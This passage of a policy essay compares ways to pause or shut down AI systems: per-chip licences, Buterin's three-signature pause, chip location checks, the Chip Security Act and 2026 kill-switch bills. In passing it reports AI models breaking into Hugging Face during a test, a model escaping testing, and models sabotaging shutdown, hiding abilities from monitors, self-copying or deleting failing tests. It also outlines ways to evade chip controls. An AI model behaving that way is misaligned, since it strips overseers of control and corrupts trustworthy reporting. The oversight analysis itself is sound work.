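2. The chip's owner sends the number to the authority, which signs a licence valid only for that number.
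3. The circuit checks the signature and adds to an allowance, which the chip uses up as it works.
4. When the allowance reaches zero, the circuit stops performing some essential task, such as directing data around the chip.

The random number prevents anyone from using a licence twice. A chip would contain thousands of these circuits, each working independently. Petrie calculates that 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5% of the area of an H100. To unlock the chip, someone would have to defeat most of them without breaking the parts they control. A determined laboratory might unlock a few chips, so the aim is to stop anyone from unlocking more than about 10,000.

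The redundancy mainly prevents evasion. It gives less protection against a wrongful shutdown, because every circuit depends on the same authority. If an attacker destroyed all copies of the signing key, the chips would never work again, so Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. A design flaw could also block legitimate use. Operators of isolated data centres might worry about letting each chip send out even the 10 kilobytes of data the process requires.

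Some of the remedies conflict. Licences that last for days would allow time to repair a broken network, but the authority could not stop a chip quickly. Under Mark Nitzberg's scheme, in which a chip needs a message every minute, the authority could stop a chip almost immediately, but any network failure would stop it just as quickly. Using different keys for different batches of chips would limit the damage if one key were stolen, but it would also make it easier to shut down a particular customer's batch.

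Petrie leaves open who would grant the licences. Since each chip needs its own licence, a government that granted them could punish one company by ignoring its requests.

### Buterin's worldwide pause

Vitalik Buterin designed a pause, described in *d/acc* (2025), that would make such favouritism difficult. He would support it if he became convinced that liability, his first choice for regulating AI, was not enough. Liability would make users, developers or companies that offer AI services pay for the damage AI causes. He also suggests holding people liable if an AI takes over their poorly protected equipment, an idea that fits well with Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on resilience.

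The shutdown control would be meant to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment, to give people time to prepare. Industrial AI hardware would contain a trusted chip that needed three signatures every week, each from a different major international body, at least one of which would have no military ties. Consumer devices would be exempt.

The same three signatures would work on every chip in the world because they would not name any device. The signers could not renew permission for one data centre without renewing it for all of them, so they could not cut off a single company or country, or exempt an army while everyone else stopped. Buterin contrasts this with shutdowns imposed by law, where governments can gradually add exceptions.

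**Collusion.** The signers might publicly refuse to sign while secretly giving valid signatures to a favoured government. As a possible defence, Buterin suggests that chips demand cryptographic proof that the signatures have appeared on a public blockchain. A chipmaker could still leave the control out of chips ordered by a military, so he also wants random inspections. The proof also wouldn't prevent the three bodies from agreeing to keep signing only if everyone accepts a condition, such as a rule about what models may say.

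Because the chips need all three signatures, any one signer could stop them all by refusing to sign or losing its key. Suppose each signer has a 1% chance per year of losing its key or refusing to sign without good reason, and a separate 1% chance of having its key stolen. If these events are independent, the risks depend on how many signatures the chips require.

| Signatures required | Yearly chance of a wrongful halt | Yearly chance that thieves could defeat a pause |
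|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | About 3% | One in a million |
| 2 of 3 | About 0.03% | About 0.03% |
| 1 of 3 | One in a million | About 3% |

Requiring two signatures instead of three would make accidental halts about a hundred times rarer, but two bodies would then have to refuse before a necessary pause could begin. Buterin chose three, which makes a pause easier to start, though a sceptic would probably choose two. The refusals might not be independent, since an international crisis could lead several bodies to refuse at once.

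A government with influence over one signer could also demand concessions from the rest of the world by threatening a halt. The halt would stop its own chips too, which would deter the United States or China much more than a country with hardly any.

**Damage to ordinary services.** Because the rule treats all chips alike, it also prevents anyone from exempting a hospital. Diagnostic software running in a data centre with the new chips would stop along with the training runs. Many of the machines on Nvidia's list, such as CT scanners, might be unaffected because they are not industrial AI hardware. The remaining 1–10% of computing power might support the most important services, but nothing in the design would reserve it for them.

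**Stockpiled signatures.** A signature that works on every chip also lacks the protection that Petrie's random numbers provide. Someone could store chips, save a year's worth of weekly signatures, and use those signatures to run the chips during the pause. To prevent this, each chip would need a clock that its owner could not alter.

A halt could also take up to a week to begin, because chips that had just received permission would keep running until it expired. The design therefore suits a slowly growing danger better than an attack already in progress.

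The larger difficulty is that installing the hardware would take years. Suppose the world's computing power doubles every year, every new chip has the control, and old chips stay in use. Chips without the control would provide half of all computing power after one year and a quarter after two. A halt could remove 90% of computing power only after more than three years, and 99% after nearly seven. Buterin expects that what requires a supercomputer today will probably be possible on a laptop five years later, and he calls both liability and the pause temporary stopgaps. By the time the system covered 99% of computing power, some of the dangerous work it was meant to prevent might run on exempt machines.

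Buterin argues that merely having the ability to pause would do developers little harm. That is true of the weekly signature when everything works, but developers would also depend for several years on three institutions, any of which could stop the system by mistake.

### Checking location without stopping the chip

A government that only wanted to catch smugglers could locate chips without being able to switch them off. Satellite positioning works badly for this, because people can fake the signals and data centre walls often block them. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains an alternative in which a trusted "landmark" server sends a message to the chip and times the reply.

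No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip takes *t* milliseconds to reply to a server, it can be at most 150 × *t* kilometres away, since the signal has to travel there and back. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of it, so the chip cannot be in mainland China. Sending the reply through another computer only adds delay, which makes the chip look farther away.

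A smuggler could instead copy the secret key that identifies the chip and have another machine near the server answer in its place. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract this key. They propose identifying each chip by small physical differences between chips. Their method recognised up to 100% of chips, though only in small tests.

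*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, estimates that a purely software-based system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, calls the cost of location verification "feasible but non-trivial" and finds serious limitations that have received too little attention. It still concludes that location checks would produce useful leads for investigators, who would then need to inspect the sites. To avoid conflicts of interest, CSET recommends that a certified third party run the servers.

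Location checks do not need a back door or a kill switch, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out. Some security specialists still object to them. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that the features the bill would require could compromise the systems the chips run. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* raises the same concern and adds that a chip's location does not reveal who is using it. The company using a server in Singapore might be American or Chinese.

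An attacker who broke into a tracking system could learn where valuable data centres are, which would help a spy or a saboteur. That is a constant risk, but a much smaller one than the risk from a system that could stop those data centres. The CAIS Action Fund, which lobbies for AI safety laws, notes that chips already report their temperature and power use, so a location reply would add to an existing stream of data.

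Nvidia now treats tracking chips differently from shutting them down. In 2025 it defended software features that users choose and control. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits.

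Engineers could also limit how many chips can work together, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses. This could prevent large training runs while still letting small groups of chips serve customers. If the manufacturer fixed the limit permanently, attackers would have no remote channel to exploit, but the limit would apply from the first day instead of staying dormant. An adjustable limit could stay unused, but somebody would need a key to change it.

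| Design | Standing cost | Wrongful use |
|---|---|---|
| Chip that stops on command | A stolen key could stop chips from the first day | Officials could stop one customer |
| Separate licence for each chip (Petrie) | Owners depend on a licensing service; losing every copy of the key disables chips permanently | Officials could refuse one customer |
| One set of signatures for all chips (Buterin) | Every new data centre depends on three institutions | Hard to single anyone out, but one signer could stop everyone |
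| Adjustable limit on connecting chips | An attacker with the key could disrupt large jobs | Officials could hold back one developer, while small jobs continue |
| Location checks | Running the servers and protecting records of where chips are | Officials could misuse the records but could not stop a chip |
| Inspections without new hardware | Inspectors' time and access to confidential sites | Officials could inspect their critics more often |

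### The Chip Security Act

American legislators first considered a more intrusive approach, then retreated from it. In May 2025 Congressman Bill Foster planned a bill that would track chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up, according to Reuters' *US Lawmaker Targets Nvidia Chip Smuggling*. That month Congressman Bill Huizenga introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) in the House. His bill required location checks on exported chips within 180 days. It also required the Commerce Department to study ways "to modify the functionality" of smuggled chips and to mandate any further mechanisms it judged appropriate, which could have included remote shutdown.

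The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a July revision, added a clause under which nothing in the Act directs the Commerce Secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. The version that Huizenga offered as an addition to the House defence bill in June 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), omits the study of ways to modify smuggled chips.

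The clause would not order the Secretary to require a kill switch, but it would not forbid one either. That is weaker than the description FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the Act, gave legislators when it said the clause "ensures" that required mechanisms do not affect how chips work. The June text also leaves the department's other export control powers untouched and allows it to require "enhanced" mechanisms after further study. To guarantee that there would be no kill switch requirement, the clause would have to say that the Secretary may not require remote shutdown under any law.

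The June text is otherwise fairly narrow. It covers chips for AI data centres, requires no physical changes to the hardware for location checks, and imposes no requirements on chips inside the United States. The department could keep a record of where each exported chip is and who is using it. That record would do little to help a government pause American laboratories, so the Act would build only part of the monitoring layer that a worldwide halt needs.

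The idea has support from both parties. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In May the Senate unanimously passed a measure that involves no tracking device. Its programme would encourage whistleblowers to report illegal exports, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Senator Warner's office.

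On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to let the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills be added to the annual defence bill. Faisal reports that his was the last approval the sponsors needed and that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than 50 years. The Act will therefore probably become law, although leaders had not released the final text by 4 December.

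Some supporters of a pause want the Chip Security Act to go further. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises the version that the House committee passed because inspections would be optional and need not be random, so a smuggler might have time to move the chips. The deadline for the basic checks had also grown from 180 days to a year, and better mechanisms might take about four years. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, would make the record of chips compulsory, partly because it could later help governments verify a treaty. A sceptic might support the record for catching smugglers but object to using it to verify a treaty, since that would turn an export control measure into preparation for an international halt.

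## The shutdown bills of 2026 and who opposed them

The Chip Security Act would help the US government find chips, but it doesn't address who may shut down an AI system. Other proposals in 2026 addressed that question. They are a harder test of the common ground between optimists and pessimists than the "Pacing the Frontier" letter was, because a bill has to specify who holds the power and what they must show before using it.

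In a September poll, six in ten US adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development to pause. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier and Klaassen (2026) cite the poll but warn that lawmakers had left it dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when they could justify it. Four American proposals answered these questions differently.

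| Proposal | Who decides | What they could stop | What they must show | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Emergency Button Act (Senate) | The company | An advanced model sold in the United States | Left to the company | Failed to advance on 16 September |
| AI Kill Switch Act (House) | The Secretary of Homeland Security | Use of a large company's model | That a serious incident has already happened | In committee in mid-September |
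| Amodei's June proposal | The government, after outside tests | Release of a model | Unacceptable risk in one of four areas | A proposal only |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A court, at the government's request | A dangerous model | Imminent catastrophic risk | Anthropic promised changes in October |

### A switch for companies to use

On 16 September Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to advance his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, which lets a bill skip months of debate but fails if a single senator objects. The bill would have required anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to give it a kill switch. Kennedy said that the companies, not the federal government, would be responsible for using the switch, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

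Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that an open-ended requirement could reach search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into a program that analyses prescriptions. The next day he told reporters that regulating a whole industry in a single day on the Senate floor would be "crazy", as WFMD's *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) reported. He offered to set up a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI and possible safeguards, but Kennedy refused because he thought another study would only cause more delay.

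Kennedy's bill would have given officials no new power to stop a model, so a sceptic who mainly fears government abuse had little reason to oppose it. Without that power, however, the bill offered weak protection. Michael Vermeer of RAND told Hall that companies have little incentive to use a kill switch, even where one is easy to build, because a shutdown disrupts their operations and helps their competitors. A company that runs a model on its own servers can usually turn it off already. The bill would have helped most where a company wanted to stop its model but had not prepared to do so.

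Paul's complaint about medical software concerned the bill's scope, which a better definition could fix. His complaint about procedure was also reasonable, since a law covering much of the economy deserves a hearing. Neither complaint shows that he would accept a narrower bill after a hearing.

One senator's objection is also poor evidence of how the other 99 would have voted. Better evidence comes from Kennedy, who said there was "no appetite" among Senate Republicans to do anything, and from an Associated Press survey of Congress. *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the survey, in which members of both parties expected no AI bill to move. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, pointed out that Congress had not even finished a budget. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment". If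 Warner is right, Congress will write its shutdown law during an emergency, which is what supporters of a dormant capacity most want to avoid.

### A switch for the government to use

A House bill would let the government order a shutdown. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, so they had not written it in response.

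The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to companies that offer an AI system as an online service and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, if developing the system took more than $100 million worth of computing power. These companies would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. They would have 15 days to report a serious incident.

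Once the Secretary of Homeland Security determined that an incident had occurred, the Secretary could order the company to respond in proportion to it. Qualifying incidents include unintended behaviour that kills ten people or causes $100 million of damage. They also include behaviour that need not harm anyone, such as a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its abilities from a monitoring system, or pursuing a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended.

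Pessimists might find this trigger too narrow because it excludes anything that happens during "structured testing". OpenAI could argue that even its models' attack on Hugging Face would not have counted, since it happened during a test. The government could reply that the test ended when the models reached somebody else's computers. Sceptics might find the trigger too broad because, outside testing, the clause about unintended goals covers a great deal. A coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program is arguably pursuing a goal its operator did not intend. An official who wanted to act against a company could usually find an incident, although the order would still have to be proportionate.

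The Secretary would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their agreement. Congress would receive a report, but the bill sets no deadline for it. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would have five days to answer. No answer would count as a refusal, and the order would remain in force throughout. The company could then challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit, which upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic. The bill does not set a date on which an order expires or require the Secretary to publish the evidence, so it lacks some of the protections that matter most during a short shutdown.

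The fine for disobeying an order could reach $20 million a day. That is about 15 times the daily revenue of the smallest company covered, but a company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in nearly $140 million a day and might rather pay than obey. The Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to take the company to court.

Officials would revise the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that. These revisions would keep the thresholds from going out of date as SB 1047's did, but a sceptic who accepted the bill because of its $500 million threshold could not rely on that figure for long. Even the original definition does not fully answer Paul's objection, because it covers systems that incorporate a frontier model. It could apply to a large enough seller of prescription software, though not to a doctor's practice.

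The listed actions all concern the use of a model. The bill does not mention stopping a training run, and it does not cover a model that a company keeps to itself, although recursive self-improvement would probably begin with such a model. But an order "may include" the listed actions, and this wording might let an official demand something else. It is therefore unclear, both to pessimists who want a power to halt development and to sceptics who oppose one, whether the bill grants it.

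Its supporters have an argument that doesn't depend on believing in catastrophe. In a statement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Mark Beall, who leads the AI Policy Network, compares the switch to the brakes that let a car travel fast. He expects developers who can monitor and shut down their agents to release products faster and win customers from rivals who cannot. But if he is right, companies already have a good commercial reason to build the switch. The law would then mainly give the government authority to order its use, which Beall's argument does little to justify.

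### California studies a switch and Britain refuses one

Two days after Paul's objection, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state officials to explore a kill switch for advanced AI. He also told them to speed up safety checks and accused President Trump of doing nothing, according to The Express Tribune's *California moves to create AI 'kill switch'* (2026). In 2024 Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely.

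For now, sceptics and pessimists can both accept an instruction to explore the idea, because it gives no one a new power to stop a model. Newsom could issue it without a vote, but a power to shut down private companies' models would probably need the legislature's approval. If California sought that power, it would have to answer the questions that Frazier and Klaassen raise, and sceptics and pessimists might no longer agree.

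In early September, members of the House of Lords asked for a kill switch on powerful AI systems used in the United Kingdom, which they considered a "vital safety net" (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*). The government had rejected the idea by the middle of the month. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) takes its title from the case against a kill switch, which was that the danger would come from systems created in the United States.

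That objection is about effectiveness. A British switch could not stop an American laboratory from training a dangerous model, so it would add little protection against a hostile superintelligence. It would be more useful against an agent damaging a British hospital's network, because officials could disconnect the machines involved no matter where the developer was based. The Lords and the government may have been thinking of different emergencies. A country with few frontier developers can reasonably reject a switch meant to pace AI development and still want one for containing incidents at home.

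### Amodei's power to block a release

By June, Anthropic, which had earlier asked for an option to slow down, was asking for more. That month Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic and other safety advocates had until then mostly sought measures that would "preserve optionality", such as transparency laws. He now thought the risks were clear enough for binding regulation modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which must certify a new airliner before its manufacturer can sell it.

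Under his plan, qualified outsiders would test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. They would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. If they found an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's release or reverse it. The testers could work for a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

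This power is only partly dormant. Officials would seldom block a release if most models passed the tests, but every frontier developer would have to pass them before each release. Kapoor and Narayanan view voluntary testing fairly favourably but oppose licensing, and a test that models must pass before release is close to a licence. Amodei also describes a further stage, in which AI resembles nuclear material more than aircraft and governments need harsher measures. He would not adopt those measures yet but would lay the foundations for them.

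To prevent abuse, Amodei would limit the power to the four dangers and add protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The limit would stop an official from openly blocking a model for its political opinions. It would not have prevented the June export order, which was based on a cybersecurity concern, so preventing abuse would depend mostly on the other protections.

A power over releases would also come too late for a model that escapes during testing, as OpenAI's did, though Amodei's proposals on security and incident reporting would help in such cases.

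Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* judged that Anthropic's ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, and predicted that critics would accuse the company of seeking strict rules to protect its dominance. A large company can afford compulsory tests more easily than a small one. The threshold would exempt most small developers until they trained a model large enough to compete.

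### The Anthropic draft and the price of reassurance

In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The government would have to convince a court that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking it. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

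The draft was more cautious than Amodei's essay. In June he had wanted the government to act on an "unacceptable" risk and to authorise and inspect any private testers. The draft required officials to go through a judge to act against the company, and it set a higher standard of proof.

A sceptic has good reason to welcome both changes. Under this bill, officials would have had to bring evidence to someone who did not work for them before withdrawing a model, whereas the Commerce Department withdrew one by private letter in June. But "imminent" is a difficult standard to apply to the dangers pessimists fear most. If a model is helping to design a more dangerous successor, the catastrophe might be months away and depend on several further steps. By the time a judge could call it imminent, the model might have spread or become able to resist a shutdown.

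The earlier formula shows why a sceptic may welcome a safeguard that a pessimist opposes. In the invented example, the sceptic refused the capacity because its expected benefit to them was $10 billion, while a 1% chance of wrongful use gave it an expected cost of $15 billion. Suppose a court hearing cuts the chance of wrongful use to 0.1%, but also cuts *s*, the improvement in the chance of a successful restriction, from 0.2 to 0.15 because some orders come too late.

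| | Without a court hearing | With a court hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptic's expected benefit | $10 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Pessimist's expected benefit | $1 trillion | $750 billion |
| Expected cost for both | $15 billion | $6 billion |
| Sceptic's net result | −$5 billion | +$1.5 billion |
| Pessimist's net result | +$985 billion | +$744 billion |

The hearing wins the sceptic's support but costs the pessimist $241 billion. The pessimist should still prefer the weaker power to none. Opposing the bill makes sense only if a stronger one has a real chance of passing, or if the weak one would take something away. The clause on state laws matters because a pessimist who accepted the draft might lose protections in California or New York in return for a federal power that officials could hardly ever use.

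The two sides might compromise on a two-stage power. Officials could hold back a model for, say, ten days based on an outside test, and would then have to persuade a judge to extend the order. This would limit the damage from a mistaken order while letting officials act on a justified one without waiting for a trial. Sceptics would still want the government to publish its evidence at the start.

Senators were negotiating another court-based approach in September. Their bill would give developers a "duty of care" to avoid catastrophic risks and let federal authorities seek injunctions against dangerous models, according to The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026). Separately, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that people close to the discussions saw only one AI safety bill with a chance before 2027.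 Its sponsors, Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Republicans Ted Cruz and Senate Majority Leader John Thune, were still writing it.

### Objections to any power and objections to its terms

Few of these critics rejected every possible shutdown power, and those who came closest mostly doubted that one would work. Examples include the British government's refusal and a warning from Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, who told CNN that a kill switch would not hold up in the long run. Hinton has nevertheless put the chance that AI eventually wipes out humanity at 10–20%.

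Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* gives reasons to doubt that a kill switch would work. A capable model may know it can be switched off, and could respond by copying itself across the internet, hiding its motives or disabling the switch. Researchers have already caught models attempting all three. The House bill would treat sabotage of a shutdown as grounds for a government order, but the company might be unable to carry out that order if the sabotage had worked.

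Hinton's doubt is therefore a stronger reason to think that a switch will stop being useful than to think that it is useless now. Companies today can generally stop the models on their own servers. As models improve, the power to stop a running system will protect people less and the power to stop its training will matter more, because a model that was never trained cannot resist. That favours the pessimists' broader proposals, which sceptics find hardest to accept.

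The other objections were about the bills' terms. Paul wanted to know which products a bill would cover. There are reasons not to leave the shutdown decision to companies (Vermeer's point about incentives) or to one official (the June export order). The safety advocates wanted a lower standard of proof than the one in Anthropic's draft.

Kristian Kersting, a professor of AI at the Technical University of Darmstadt, objected to a different set of proposals that Amodei made in September, including permanent evaluators inside the leading companies. He called them "regulatory capture" because a few large companies would define danger for themselves and choose their own inspectors. His complaint overlaps with the criticism of unlicensed evaluators in Anthropic's draft. People who distrust the companies and people who fear their models can both ask for independent, government-approved evaluators,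 and sceptics who support audits would have little reason to refuse.

The standard of proof is much harder to settle, because the two camps disagree about whether abuse or delay would do more harm.

The government still has some power even though these bills failed. When the Commerce Department withdrew its June order, it reserved the right to reconsider, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). A senator who blocks a shutdown bill to protect the industry still leaves companies exposed to this older power, whose limits are less clear.

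### The antitrust suit

If legislation stalls, companies could try to agree on a test result that would make all of them stop, which is roughly what Anthropic says a credible slowdown requires. But American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, because customers may end up paying more for less.

On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had called for slower development the previous weekend, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly backed him. Executives can favour the same policy without agreeing to follow it, so the subscribers would need to show more than similar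 statements. But even a weak case can make a company's lawyers wary of meetings with rivals.

Amodei had already asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering talks about safety. Altman thought the companies did not need to wait for one. Kersting saw Amodei's request as a sign of regulatory capture. The concern is reasonable, because companies allowed to discuss when to slow down could use the same meetings to protect their market. A government order would avoid much of this problem, because each company would be obeying the law and would not need to bargain with its competitors. A company's decision to shut down its own model, as Kennedy's bill envisaged, would also avoid much of it.

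In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Such guidance might confirm that companies may warn one another about a dangerous capability but may not agree on release dates. That would make it legally safer for them to share the information a monitoring layer needs. An agreement to jointly stop training would remain legally risky and would probably still require action by Congress.
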